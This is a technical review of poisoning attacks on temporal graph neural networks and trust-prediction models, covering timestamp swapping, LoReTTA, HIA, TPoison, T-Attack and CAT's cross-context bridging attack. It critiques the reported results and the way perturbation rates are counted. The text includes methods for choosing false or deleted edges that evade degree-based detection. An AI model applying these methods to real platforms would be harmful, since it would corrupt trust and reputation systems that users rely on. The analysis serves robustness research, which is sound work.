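In computer security, falsifying timestamps is called timestomping. *Timeliness* (2023), a paper on systems that depend on fresh data, traces the term to malware attacks in which intruders change a harmful file's timestamp to escape detection. In a trust network, the equivalent would be to keep every rating and change only its recorded time.

Changing the order of events can change what a model stores. Suppose again that Ana's memory is 0.8 and that each interaction replaces it with 70% of its old value plus 30% of her partner's. If she interacts first with a partner whose value is 0.7 and then with one whose value is −0.6, her memory ends at about 0.36. If the attacker swaps the two timestamps, her memory ends at about 0.48, even though both interactions are genuine. A swap can also change the time gaps that the model encodes and which neighbours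 count as recent.

Swapping timestamps between existing edges changes neither any user's degree nor the overall distribution of timestamps, so checks on those two quantities would not detect it. The attack is difficult because the attacker would need access to alter the site's stored records.

There seems to be no published experiment in which an attacker alters a limited share of genuine training timestamps to damage a GNN. Lee and colleagues mention false transaction times when they motivate T-Spear, but T-Spear only adds edges. The closest evidence is in *Interpreting Timestamp Permutations in Dynamic Link Prediction*, where Karpov, Kuleshov and colleagues (2026) tested how far models rely on time. They shuffled the timestamps of all past events in MOOC, an online-course dataset, and trained models on the shuffled data.

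Karpov and colleagues tested each model on 61,763 questions. In each one, the model had to rank a real interaction above one random alternative, so guessing would score 50%. TCL, which uses each node's 20 latest interactions, scored 81.9% after normal training and 73.9% after training on shuffled times. DyGFormer, which uses much longer histories, lost about 22 percentage points. Almost all of this loss came from training on the shuffled times. When Karpov and colleagues left the trained models unchanged and shuffled only the history used at test time, TCL lost 0.03 points and DyGFormer about 0.4. For TCL, 68% of the test questions had the same inputs as without shuffling, because later events had pushed the shuffled ones out of the 20 latest.

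In a broader comparison of five models on four datasets, training on shuffled timestamps changed average precision by between −24 and +2 points, and by less than 0.2 points in half of the 20 model-dataset pairs. On LastFM, a dataset of people's music listening, TCL lost 24 points and DyGFormer only 0.2, although DyGFormer was the more sensitive of the two on MOOC.

These figures are a poor guide to what an attacker could do. Karpov and colleagues shuffled every past timestamp, which no attacker could do unnoticed. They also shuffled a quarter, half or three-quarters of the events, but only with already trained models, so the effect of poisoning a limited share is still unknown. A random shuffle also only destroys timing information, whereas an attacker would look for swaps that teach the model a false pattern.

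Other experiments alter times without changing the training data. *Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction* (2026) shuffled test data and found that TGN's scores fell clearly while JODIE's did not. JODIE was the model most damaged by T-Spear's false edges, so a model can apparently be sensitive to false edges but not to false times. In *MuTGN*, Rahmani, Guilloteau and Bautista (2026) trained an anomaly detector on normal data and tested whether it flagged sequences of activity in an abnormal order.

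### Deleting edges as well as adding them

Jeon and colleagues' High Impact Attack (HIA) spends its budget on both deletions and insertions. It trains a TGN surrogate, using only the training portion of the data, and ranks nodes by a weighted score:

$$\text{Impact}(v)=0.5\,\Delta d_v+0.3\,C_B(v)+0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

Here $\Delta d_v$ is the recent growth in the node's degree, $C_B(v)$ measures how many shortest paths pass through it, and $d_v^{\text{intra}}$ counts its edges within its own community. The growth term makes the attack favour nodes that are becoming important. HIA then deletes edges of high-ranking nodes that the surrogate rates as very likely, and inserts edges that it rates as very unlikely.

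On Wikipedia at $p=0.3$, HIA reduced TGN's MRR from 80.5 to 46.3. Deletions alone reduced it to 50.9 and insertions alone to 52.5, so the two were about equally harmful, and combining them lowered MRR slightly further. On Bitcoin-OTC, the trust network, HIA lowered MRR by an average of 29.5% across four victims, compared with 17.7% for T-Spear in the same experiments.

### How LoReTTA scores edges and moments

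LoReTTA, by Pal and colleagues, also deletes and inserts edges but does not train a surrogate. The attacker sees the training data but knows nothing about the victim model. The attack first removes the edges that seem most important, then inserts a replacement for each.

Pal and colleagues tried 16 ways of choosing which edges to remove. Four merge all edges up to a given moment into one static graph and score each edge by a simple measure, such as the degrees of its endpoints. One picks edges at random. The other 11 use temporal PageRank to take account of time.

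Ordinary PageRank imagines a walker who follows edges at random, and it ranks nodes by how often the walker arrives. In temporal PageRank, the walker can only move forward in time and tends to leave a node soon after arriving. Each walk $z$ has a weight

$$c(z\mid t)=(1-\beta)\prod_i\beta^{\,n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of interactions that the $i$-th intermediate node starts between the walker's arrival and departure, including the one the walker takes. The constant $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so every interaction the walker passes up lowers the weight.

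Suppose Ben rates Ana on Monday, and Ana rates Chloe on Tuesday and Dan on Wednesday. With $\beta=0.5$, the walk from Ben through Ana to Chloe has twice the weight of the walk to Dan. Dividing each weight by the total for all walks of the same length from Ben gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If Ana had rated Chloe on Sunday instead, there would be no walk from Ben to Chloe, because Ana's rating would have come before Ben's.

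The importance of node $u$ at time $t$ adds up the probabilities of all walks that end there:

$$r(u,t)=\sum_{v}\sum_{k}(1-\alpha)\alpha^k\sum_{z:\,v\to u,\ |z|=k}\Pr(z\mid t)$$

The factor $\alpha^k$ makes long walks count for less. The scores of all nodes at one moment form a list $r^{(t)}$, and the drift score measures how much the list has changed since the previous timestamp:

$$\delta^{(t_i)}=d\big(r^{(t_i)},\,r^{(t_{i-1})}\big)$$

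The result depends on which distance $d$ is used. Suppose the importance of Ana, Ben and Chloe changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Cosine distance, which compares only the proportions of the numbers, gives a drift of 0.11. Jaccard distance compares the sets of top-ranked users. If only the top two count, it gives zero, because they are still Ana and Ben.

LoReTTA ranks the timestamps by drift and removes the edges at the highest-ranked ones until it has used up the budget. The Wikipedia dataset has 157,474 edits in a month, an average of one every 17 seconds, so few timestamps contain more than one. What Pal and colleagues describe as volatile periods are therefore mostly single edits on this dataset, and LoReTTA in effect selects the edits that most changed the ranking of users and pages.

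A related score, temporal EdgeRank (TER), divides the temporal PageRank of each node active at a timestamp by the node's total number of outgoing edges, then sums the results.

### Replacements that keep the degrees

For each removed edge, LoReTTA draws a new timestamp from the distribution of the original ones and looks for two recently active nodes to connect that have never interacted. These limits resemble T-Spear's. LoReTTA also tracks how many edges each node has lost and gained, to keep each node's degree about the same. For example, if the attack removes Ana–Ben and Chloe–Dan, it can insert Ana–Dan and Chloe–Ben, and all four people still have as many edges as before. If LoReTTA runs out of valid pairs, it draws a new set of timestamps.

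The limits can conflict. In a test by Pal and colleagues, requiring both nodes to have been active within 400 seconds noticeably changed some nodes' degrees, because few nodes were available at quiet times. A window of 1,800 seconds preserved the degrees, but a small fraction of the edges joined nodes that had not been active recently enough.

The budget is also ambiguous. Pal and colleagues define it as a limit on total removals and insertions, yet their procedure removes as many edges as the budget allows and then replaces each one. Followed literally, LoReTTA's procedure at $p=0.3$ removes 30% of the training edges and adds another 30%, twice as many changes as T-Spear makes at the same nominal rate.

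### Results against undefended models

Pal and colleagues tested LoReTTA at $p=0.3$ on Wikipedia, UCI, MOOC and Enron (emails between 184 employees of the energy company). They attacked four models, TGN, JODIE, TGAT and DySAT, but the last two ran out of memory on MOOC, which leaves 14 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows TGN's MRR, averaged over five runs.

| Attack on TGN | Wikipedia | UCI | MOOC | Enron |
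|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 44.2 | 61.8 | 27.9 |
| Random insertion | 69.8 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| T-Spear | 69.8 | 30.9 | 32.1 | 27.2 |
| Removal only, by degree | 50.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 47.6 |
| LoReTTA, random removal | 62.1 | 17.4 | 29.1 | 27.5 |
| LoReTTA, degree | 66.2 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 12.3 |
| LoReTTA, cosine drift | 54.1 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 20.3 |

The paper's headline figure is an average degradation of 29.47% across the four datasets and four models. This equals the mean of the four maximum drops in the paper's abstract (42.0 for MOOC, 31.5 for Wikipedia, 28.8 for UCI and 15.6 for Enron), so it is apparently not an average over the 14 combinations. At least three of the four are the largest drops in TGN's MRR, measured in points rather than as a share of the clean score.

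The average relative loss is higher, at 44.7% over the 14 combinations, based on the losses Pal and colleagues list for five main variants of LoReTTA. The average was 26% on Wikipedia, 41% on Enron, 57% on UCI and 65% on MOOC. TGAT on Wikipedia lost only 6% on average, and the TER variant raised its MRR by 8%.

The simple degree score did the most damage on average, with a loss of 49%. Among the temporal scores, cosine drift caused a loss of 44% and TER 37%. The drift scores did better on Wikipedia, but the results overall give little support to the idea that an attacker needs to find special moments.

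Comparing these variants with random removal helps separate the effects of the attack's two stages. On UCI, random removal followed by LoReTTA's replacements lowered TGN's score to 17.4, about the same as removal by degree. On Wikipedia, the same combination was the most damaging of all 16 variants against JODIE and DySAT. The choice of edges to remove therefore added little in those cases. It mattered much more on MOOC and Enron. On Enron, random removal with replacement left TGN's score almost at its clean level.

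Surprisingly, removing edges without replacing them often did more harm on Wikipedia than LoReTTA did. Pal and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia users edit pages on a few related subjects, and that replacement edges between unrelated subjects help the model generalise, which partly undoes the damage. They do not test this explanation directly.

The Enron results are stranger, because every removal-only attack raised the scores of all four models far above their clean values. TGN's score rose from 27.9 to between 41.0 and 53.8. Some of Enron's repeated emails may be noise, but it is hard to see why deleting 30% of the edges at random should improve MRR by 13 points. Differences between the clean and attacked runs could also have caused the increases. Without an explanation, LoReTTA's losses on Enron are less reliable than those on the other datasets.

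### Why the T-Spear scores differ from the originals

In T-Spear's own paper, TGN scored 60.0 on Wikipedia, 48.2 on MOOC and 41.6 on UCI under the attack. The scores were quite different in the rerun by Pal and colleagues, at 69.8, 32.1 and 30.9.

Pal and colleagues attribute the difference to having poisoned only the training data, not the validation and test data as well. This explanation fits the results on Wikipedia, where the smaller attack did less harm, but not those on MOOC and UCI, where it did far more. Training on poisoned data and testing on clean data might harm a model because the two don't match, but it is unclear why this did not happen on Wikipedia.

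The scores under random insertion changed in the same way, from 55.4 to 31.9 on MOOC and from 42.5 to 30.9 on UCI, so the cause is probably the setup rather than T-Spear. Pal and colleagues' clean scores match those of Lee and colleagues to the decimal wherever both papers report them, including the variation between runs. Independent runs would rarely agree so closely, which suggests that Pal and colleagues reused the earlier clean scores. If their own setup gave lower clean scores on MOOC and UCI, part of the apparent damage from every attack on those datasets, including LoReTTA, would come from the setup.

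In the rerun, T-Spear also loses its advantage over random edges. Averaged over the 14 combinations, T-Spear reduced MRR by 23.8% and random insertion reduced it by 24.9%. Even against TGN, the model T-Spear's surrogate imitates, the two attacks performed almost equally.

### How strong the case against surrogates is

Pal and colleagues object that surrogates take a lot of computation, that T-Spear needs too much data, and that its success depends on the surrogate's accuracy. Their timings support the point about computation. Including surrogate training, T-Spear took 72 minutes on Wikipedia and 122 on MOOC, while LoReTTA took 6 and 27. But two hours on one graphics card is not much of an obstacle for anyone who can tamper with a platform's data on this scale. Jeon and colleagues found that generating T-Spear's edges on Wikipedia took only 22 to 79 seconds, so most of the 72 minutes probably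 went into training the surrogate, which the attacker has to do only once.

LoReTTA can require a lot of storage on large networks. Pal and colleagues store a temporal PageRank score for every node at every timestamp, which comes to about a billion numbers for the Wikipedia training data. Drift can be calculated using only the scores from two consecutive timestamps, so a program could avoid storing them all at once.

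The objection about data applies to how Lee and colleagues tested T-Spear rather than to surrogates in general, since HIA trains its surrogate on the training portion alone. More data did not necessarily help LoReTTA either. Its degree variant reduced TGN's MRR to 60.8 when the attacker knew 20% of the Wikipedia training data, but only to 67.1 when the attacker knew 80%. Cosine drift was about equally effective at both levels.

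Dependence on the surrogate's accuracy is the most serious objection in principle, because an inaccurate surrogate is a poor guide to which edges are unlikely. But LoReTTA's lead over T-Spear does not show that surrogates are useless, since LoReTTA also deletes edges and may make twice as many changes. HIA, which uses a surrogate to help delete edges, brought TGN down to 46.3 on Wikipedia, lower than any version of LoReTTA did. On MOOC, HIA brought TGN down to 38.0 and LoReTTA brought it down to 19.8. A fair test would give a method with a surrogate and one without the same numbers of deletions and insertions, and vary only how they choose the edges.

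LoReTTA also requires the attacker to have less knowledge but more power to change the graph. At $p=0.3$ on Wikipedia, the attacker has to delete about 33,000 genuine edits before adding any false ones. Ordinary accounts on a trust platform could not make equivalent deletions. Pal and colleagues did not test LoReTTA on a trust network.

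## Attacks that fit neither class cleanly

In *CAT*, Wang and colleagues divide attacks into local, trust-oriented ones and global, GNN-oriented ones, which combines differences in the attacker's aim, knowledge and method. In slides for a February 2026 talk on the model, they add that one class targets trust prediction and the other targets the GNN itself, but this distinction does not help much when the trust predictor is a GNN.

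The definitions and the attacks suggest four ways to distinguish the two classes. The table shows how each applies to one trust-oriented attack and four attacks that researchers would normally call GNN-oriented.

| Attack | Usual class | Aim | Realistic times or endpoints | Surrogate | Sees the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding bad-mouthing in *CAT* | trust | chosen users | times | no | yes |
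| Nettack | GNN | chosen nodes | no | yes | yes |
| Structack | GNN | all predictions | no | no | yes, links only |
| T-Spear | GNN | all predictions | both | yes | yes |
| LoReTTA | GNN | all predictions | both | no | training portion |

Classifying attacks by whether their aim is local or global fails for Nettack, a GNN-oriented attack that makes a GNN misclassify particular nodes. It is also less reliable for bad-mouthing, which targets individuals, because *TrustGuard* (Wang et al.) measured its effect on the whole test set.

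Attacks in both classes can imitate real behaviour. Lee and colleagues built realistic times and endpoints into T-Spear, and Wang and colleagues used the same approach to choose times for the false edges in their colluding attack. Bad-mouthing imitates fraudsters and T-Spear imitates honest users, but this difference doesn't cleanly separate the classes, because an on-off attacker imitates both in turn.

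Use of a surrogate model does not cleanly separate the two classes. LoReTTA (Pal and colleagues) and Structack do not use one, and a slanderer could.

A real slanderer needs to know only the victim's name, but the simulated slander attacks in *TrustGuard* and *DGTEN* use about as much knowledge of the network as Structack's attacker has. Both choose victims using everyone's ratings, and DGTEN's version also chooses attackers by their distance from the victim.

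### What the attacker optimises

A better criterion is the quantity the attacker wants to change. If $\tilde E$ is the set of false edges and $S$ the set of victims, a slanderer wants to solve the first of these problems and someone attacking the model wants to solve the second:

$$\min_{\tilde E}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S}\hat T_v(\tilde E)\qquad\qquad \max_{\tilde E}\ L_{\text{test}}(\tilde E)$$

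Here $\hat T_v$ is the trust that the poisoned model predicts others will place in user $v$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the model's average error on the test set. Lowering $\hat T_v$ can conflict with raising $L_{\text{test}}$. If Ana later turns out to be a cheat, a successful smear against her makes the model more accurate.

Classifying attacks by the attacker's goal separates bad-mouthing from T-Spear, Structack and LoReTTA, but the goal does not determine how the attacker picks the edges. An attacker who wants to damage one user's reputation could train a surrogate model and search for the ten accounts whose distrust would lower that user's predicted trust the most, much as Nettack does to change a node's predicted class. This attack would have a trust-oriented goal but use a method associated with GNN-oriented attacks.

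Attacks are easier to classify by two separate properties, what they are meant to harm and how the attacker picks the changes. Bad-mouthing targets chosen people and follows a fixed rule. Random edges, DICE and Structack also follow fixed rules but aim to harm predictions in general. Nettack, Metattack and T-Spear use a model to pick the changes. Nettack targets chosen nodes, while the other two target predictions in general.

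In the CAT results, colluding bad-mouthing and T-Spear differ in both goal and method, so a difference in damage cannot be attributed to either factor alone. Wang and colleagues also score both attacks by overall performance, so their colluding attack in practice serves as a fixed-rule attack on the whole model.

### TPoison: a surrogate-guided attack with false trust votes

In *TPoison*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) poison a trust-prediction model with false votes of trust between existing users. They call the setting grey-box because the attacker knows the network but not the victim model's architecture or weights. The attack budget covers both changed relationships and changed votes.

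To avoid detection, the attack has to preserve the degree distribution. In many social networks this roughly follows a power law, in which the number of users with $r$ links falls in proportion to $r^{-\alpha}$. Zhao and colleagues estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha\approx 1+n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the number of links of user $i$, and the sum covers the $n$ users with at least $r_{\min}$ links. A statistical test then compares the original and poisoned networks, and the attack keeps only changes that leave the two distributions similar.

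For example, four users with 2, 3, 4 and 8 links give an exponent of 2.10 if $r_{\min}$ is 2. Linking the two least connected users lowers it to 1.92, while linking the two most connected lowers it only to 2.01. The test therefore discourages edges between users with few links, which are the edges that Structack adds.

The surrogate is the simplified GCN from Nettack, which treats every edge as undirected. Trust is directed, so Zhao and colleagues split the network into an "input" graph and an "output" graph, make each one symmetric, and combine the scores from both. However, their formulas split the votes by how the users are numbered. Votes from lower-numbered to higher-numbered users go into one graph, and votes in the opposite direction go into the other. This puts two users' votes on each other in separate graphs, but each graph still mixes the votes a user gives with the votes they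 receive.

The attack then works greedily. It scores every permitted change by its effect on the surrogate's predictions, makes the highest-scoring change, and repeats until the budget runs out.

Zhao and colleagues attacked Guardian, which they trained on 80% of the votes and tested on the rest. They used three networks: Advogato, where free-software developers certify one another at four levels; PGP, where people vouch for one another's encryption keys; and Bitcoin-OTC, with its ratings grouped into four bands. The table shows the percentage of trust levels that Guardian predicted correctly.

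| Dataset | Clean | Random, 5% | TPoison, 5% | Random, 20% | TPoison, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advogato | 73.0 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| PGP | 87.3 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 80.0 | 64.5 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 89.8 | 87.8 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 76.0 |

At the 20% rate, TPoison lowered accuracy by 12.6, 22.8 and 13.8 percentage points. On PGP, a 5% rate was enough to cause about four-fifths of that damage. Careful selection mattered more for TPoison's votes than for T-Spear's edges. Random votes did between 20% and 54% as much damage as TPoison at the 20% rate, while random edges did 78% as much as T-Spear.

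Some of the damage may have come from the test data, though. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they split the votes before or after the attack. If they split them afterwards, the test set contained false votes, which would lower the measured accuracy even if training had gone perfectly.

TPoison is GNN-oriented in both goal and method, since it aims to lower overall accuracy and uses a surrogate model to do so. It seems borderline only because, like a slander attack, it uses false trust votes from existing accounts. A platform that found one of these votes could not tell which kind of attack it belonged to without checking whether the whole set of votes targeted a few victims.

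### T-Attack: changing ratings and features but no edges

In *T-Attack*, Wen, Jiang and He (2026) change the recorded level of some existing ratings and the numerical features that describe each user, without adding or deleting any edges. They argue that most defences look for added or deleted edges and so could miss such an attack.

These features come from Node2vec, a method that takes random walks through the network and gives users who appear on the same walks similar lists of numbers. The surrogate combines the features with the ratings, in much the same way as Guardian. The attack runs as follows:

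1. Train the surrogate on the original network.
2. For each pair of users, note the trust level that the surrogate considers least likely.
3. Train a small neural network to alter the users' features so that the surrogate predicts those unlikely levels.
4. Find the shortest chains of trust between two users with no direct link. In each chain, consider changing the rating nearest the trustee, and pick the chain where the change produces the largest gradient in the surrogate.
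5. Change that rating to the level the surrogate considers least likely, up to a limit of 5% of all ratings in the main experiments.

The loss in step 3 includes two penalties that keep the altered features $\hat u$ close to the originals $u$:

$$L=L_{\text{wrong level}}+\frac{a}{N}\sum\lVert\hat u-u\rVert^2+\frac{b}{N}\sum\big(1-\cos(\hat u,u)\big)$$

The first penalty limits the distance between the two lists of numbers and the second limits the angle between them. Both $a$ and $b$ are 2 in the main experiments.

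Step 4 can look like bad-mouthing. If Ben trusts Chloe and Chloe gives Ana the top rating, the attack may replace Chloe's rating of Ana with the lowest one. Ben's predicted trust in Ana then falls because the chain of trust between them is broken. But the attack can also raise ratings, and it isn't aimed at Ana herself.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for two victims at the 5% rate. GATrust is a trust-prediction model that uses attention. Grab is a gradient-based attack that adds and deletes edges, as Metattack does.

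| Attack | Guardian, Advogato | Guardian, PGP | GATrust, Advogato | GATrust, PGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 0.864 | 0.746 | 0.873 |
| Random changes to ratings | 0.694 | 0.821 | 0.712 | 0.843 |
| Metattack | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.698 | 0.821 |
| Grab | 0.628 | 0.773 | 0.675 | 0.808 |
| T-Attack, ratings only | 0.642 | 0.813 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| T-Attack, features only | 0.617 | 0.776 | 0.658 | 0.792 |
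| T-Attack, both | 0.586 | 0.736 | 0.644 | 0.773 |

The full attack did the most damage in every column. It hurt Guardian more than GATrust, as expected, since its surrogate resembles Guardian. But most of its lead comes from the altered features, which the 5% limit does not cover. When it changed only ratings, T-Attack was weaker than Grab in all four columns, and on PGP it did about as much harm as random rating changes. The comparison also put the edge-based attacks at a disadvantage, because Wen and colleagues assigned random trust levels to the edges those attacks added.

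Two of the three researchers, Wen and Jiang, had also worked on TPoison, but they did not include it in the comparison.

It is unclear whether T-Attack is a poisoning or an evasion attack, and Wen and colleagues call it neither. They write that the altered network replaces the original as the victim's input, but not whether they retrained the victim on it. The search for changes resembles evasion because the surrogate's weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in Metattack. But T-Attack alters ratings in the training set, and the experiments compare it with Metattack, which is a poisoning attack. The design is therefore best described as evasion that could also be used for poisoning. If Wen and colleagues did not retrain the victims, their results do not measure the effect of poisoning, and the attack falls outside both classes.

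The attack also requires unusual access. An ordinary user can change their own ratings but not Chloe's, and nobody outside the platform can edit the Node2vec features, which the platform calculates from the network. Since T-Attack leaves the links intact, recalculating the features from those links would undo the attack's changes to the features.

### CAT's cross-context bridging attack

Wang and colleagues designed the third hard-to-classify attack themselves, to exploit a specific feature of CAT. They call it adaptive and treat it as separate from both classes.

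CAT predicts trust separately for each context, which on Epinions means a product category. It represents a category by the average embedding of its products. It then combines the predictions into one overall prediction:

$$\tilde w_{ij}=\sum_k g_k\,\tilde w_{ijk}$$

Here $\tilde w_{ijk}$ is the predicted trust of user $i$ in user $j$ within category $k$, and $g_k$ is the learned importance of that category. The weights add up to 1. Ben might trust Ana's advice on cameras but not on clothes, and the model can represent this only if it can tell the two categories apart. The attack tries to blur them with false product ratings:

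- **Contexts.** The attacker picks two different categories at random, say electronics and clothing.
- **Colluders.** The attacker recruits users who have rated many electronics products. Their behaviour is the most typical of that category, so when they start rating clothes in large numbers, the two categories appear to have the same kind of audience.
- **Ratings.** Each colluder rates randomly chosen clothes. Wang and colleagues balance the number of colluders against the number of ratings each one adds, but they do not give either figure.
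- **Timestamps.** The false ratings are spread evenly over the whole period of the dataset, so that they don't form a burst.

The false ratings affect CAT before it learns anything about trust. Its initial embeddings come from walks that go from a user to a product, to another product in the same category, and then to someone who rated that product. A colluder who used to appear only on walks through electronics now also appears on walks through clothing, which probably pulls the embeddings of the two groups together.

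Spreading the dates of the false ratings evenly hides them less well than copying the real distribution of dates. If few people used the site in its early years, the false ratings from those years would stand out.

The volume would be even more conspicuous. Wang and colleagues tested rates of 5% to 20%. Epinions has 265,189 product ratings in 25 categories, or about 10,600 per category. If the rates refer to product ratings, the attack adds about 13,300 ratings to a single category at 5% and 53,000 at 20%. An average category has about 500 products, so at 20% more than 100 colluders would each have to rate every product in it.

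CAT's MRR fell by at most 3.72% for observed users and 8.33% for unobserved users. Both drops are larger than under T-Spear or colluding bad-mouthing, although for observed users the difference from T-Spear is small. Wang and colleagues suggest that unobserved users suffered more because blurred categories make it harder to learn patterns that carry over to new users.

They also attacked a version of CAT without context-aware aggregation, the step that learns the weights $g_k$. This version's largest drops were 11.45% and 9.77%, and they conclude that the learned weights are critical to CAT's robustness.

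However, the results for both versions list only the full model's clean score for each group of users. In a separate experiment without an attack, Wang and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a plain average, which lowered the MRR to 0.5642 for observed users and 0.3859 for unobserved ones. If they attacked this same version and measured its drops from the full model's clean scores, part of each drop came from the averaging rather than the attack. The table separates the two effects, with the lowest scores calculated from the published percentages.

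| Version and users | Own clean MRR | Lowest MRR under attack | Published drop | Drop from own clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAT, observed | 0.6025 | 0.580 | 3.72% | 3.7% |
| Full CAT, unobserved | 0.4082 | 0.374 | 8.33% | 8.3% |
| No learned weights, observed | 0.5642 | 0.534 | 11.45% | 5.4% |
| No learned weights, unobserved | 0.3859 | 0.368 | 9.77% | 4.6% |

On this reading, the learned weights still reduce the loss in score for observed users, but by much less than the published figures suggest. The scores at the 5% rate support this reading, because the version without learned weights scored 0.5748 for observed users, above its own clean score. For unobserved users, that version lost a smaller share of its score than the full model did. The full model still had the higher MRR under attack for both groups of users.

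The experiment also lacks a control that adds the same number of random product ratings across all categories, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from blurring two categories and how much from the extra noise. An attacker who knew CAT's design could do more damage. CAT gives some categories more weight than others, so the attacker could estimate which ones matter most instead of picking two at random.

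Like bad-mouthing, the bridging attack uses colluding accounts, but it aims to lower the model's overall performance rather than ruin a particular victim's reputation. That goal places it with T-Spear. It picks its changes by a fixed rule, which Wang and colleagues derived from CAT's design rather than from a surrogate. Being adaptive does not make it a third class, because a bad-mouthing attacker who knew how CAT works could adapt too, for example by giving the false ratings late dates.

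## Perturbation rate: how the size of an attack is counted

The perturbation rate $p$ is the number of edges the attacker adds or removes, divided by the number of original edges:

$$p=\frac{|E_{\text{added}}|+|E_{\text{removed}}|}{|E|}$$

Researchers usually choose $p$ first and calculate the budget $\Delta$ from it, which is the largest whole number of changes that the rate allows:

$$\Delta=\lfloor p\,|E|\rfloor$$

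For example, the Citeseer citation network has 3,668 edges, so a rate of 5% gives 183.4, which rounds down to 183 changes.

The perturbation rate is higher than the share of false edges in the poisoned data. If the attacker only adds edges, a rate of $p$ makes that share $p/(1+p)$, which is 4.8% at a rate of 5% and 23% at a rate of 30%. The share of false training examples can be even lower. CAT trains on as many random unlinked pairs as trust links, so at a rate of 5%, about 2.4% of its training examples would be false links.

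The formula does not specify which edges belong to $E$, how to count an edge that the attacker replaces, or which part of the network's history the attacker may change. Researchers define these differently, so the same rate can describe attacks of very different sizes.

### What 5% means on Epinions

Wang and colleagues define $p$ in the CAT experiments as the ratio of added adversarial links to original links. They do not specify which links count as original. Their version of Epinions has 311,158 trust links and 265,189 product ratings, and in the robustness tests the model trains on the earliest 70% of the trust links. The budget depends on which of these edges are included:

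| Edges counted as original | Number | Budget at 5% | Budget at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust links, training period (70%) | 217,810 | 10,890 | 43,562 |
| Trust links, training and validation (85%) | 264,484 | 13,224 | 52,896 |
| All trust links | 311,158 | 15,557 | 62,231 |
| All trust links and ratings | 576,347 | 28,817 | 115,269 |

The largest budget is 2.6 times the smallest. If the attacker spread 28,817 false links over the training and validation periods, they would amount to 11% of the genuine trust links in those periods, more than twice the stated rate.

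The second row is the most likely base for T-Spear, because the attack adds a fixed fraction to each batch of links, and Wang and colleagues added false links only in the training and validation periods. Their colluding attack has no such rule, and its base is harder to infer. If the two attacks used different bases, the results at "5%" are for attacks of different sizes.

The number of false edges at a given rate depends as much on the dataset as on the base used to calculate the rate. The version of Epinions in Stanford's SNAP collection has 841,372 edges, so a 5% attack on it would need 42,068 false edges. Papers could avoid the ambiguity by reporting the number of false edges with the rate.

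### Replaced edges and repeated interactions

T-Spear only adds edges, so its perturbation rate counts only the false edges it adds. In their Structack experiments, Hussain and colleagues gave every attack the same total number of changes, so attacks that also delete edges had to split it between additions and deletions.

LoReTTA's procedure appears to make twice as many changes as the budget Pal and colleagues define. On Wikipedia at a 30% perturbation rate, the definition would allow about 16,500 removals and as many additions, but the procedure makes about 33,000 of each. Among attacks that alter ratings, T-Attack counts a changed rating as one change, although deleting the old rating and adding a new one would count as two.

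In time-stamped data, $|E|$ is the number of interactions rather than the number of linked pairs, so two people who exchange ten messages contribute ten edges. The difference is large in Enron, which has 125,235 emails but only 16,836 possible pairs among its 184 employees. At a perturbation rate of 30%, LoReTTA's procedure, followed literally, removes 26,299 emails from the training period and inserts as many false ones. Pal and colleagues require each false edge to join two nodes that have never interacted, but there are fewer possible pairs than false emails, so some pairs must receive several.

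The attacker thus has enough false emails to connect every pair of strangers in the company. On Bitcoin-OTC, 5,881 users form about 17 million pairs, so the 10,677 false ratings at a 30% perturbation rate would involve at most 0.06% of those pairs.

### Which periods the attacker changes

The three main sets of experiments on time-stamped graphs differ in which parts of the history the attacker changes:

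| Experiments | Changes | Periods changed | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Spear, Lee and colleagues | additions | training, validation and test | 10% to 30% |
| CAT, Wang and colleagues | additions | training and validation | 5% to 20% |
| LoReTTA, Pal and colleagues | removals and additions | training | mostly 30% |

All three score the model only on real test edges. At a 30% perturbation rate on Wikipedia, T-Spear adds 47,242 false edits if it covers the whole history and 33,069 if it covers only the training period. Pal and colleagues reran T-Spear with the smaller number, so their results and the original ones come from attacks of different sizes, even though the rate is the same.

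False edges in the validation period can affect which version of the model the researchers keep. Lee and colleagues stopped training early if the MRR on the validation edges had not improved for ten passes through the data. They included the false edges in this score, so at a 30% perturbation rate almost a quarter of the edges the model was supposed to predict were false. A version that had learned to predict false edges could therefore score higher than one that had learned to ignore them.

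Pal and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the validation data clean. But a platform would probably take its validation data from its own recent records, which the attacker may also have poisoned, so a clean validation set is realistic only if someone has checked it.

### False edges that arrive after training

Changing the test period raises a different problem, because models with a memory keep updating it after training, although their weights stay fixed.

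Suppose a simplified model predicts whom Ben will contact next by multiplying his memory by each candidate's. Ben's memory is 0.7, Ana's is 0.8 and Chloe's is 0.6. Ana scores 0.56 and Chloe 0.42, so the model correctly ranks Ana first. Then a false interaction during the test period lowers Ana's memory to 0.38. Her score drops to 0.27, which puts her second and halves the reciprocal rank for this prediction, although the model was trained entirely on clean data.

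The false interaction also resets the time since Ana was last active, which TGN uses when it processes her next real interaction. Models without a memory can also be affected if they look up a user's recent partners. At a 30% perturbation rate, a list of someone's ten latest partners would contain about two false ones on average.

This part of the attack is evasion, so T-Spear's published results combine the effects of poisoning and evasion. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one model on clean data and testing it on the poisoned stream, and training another on poisoned data and testing it on the clean stream.

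The other two protocols come closer to measuring poisoning alone, although a memory model still starts the test with memories that false edges from earlier periods have altered. The distinction would be hard to maintain on a live platform. If the platform retrains its model every week, a false rating is both an input to the current model and a training example for the next one.

### Why equal rates can take unequal effort

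Two attacks with the same number of false edges can require very different amounts of work. The attacker's total cost could be written as

$$C=c_a A+c_+|E_{\text{added}}|+c_-|E_{\text{removed}}|$$

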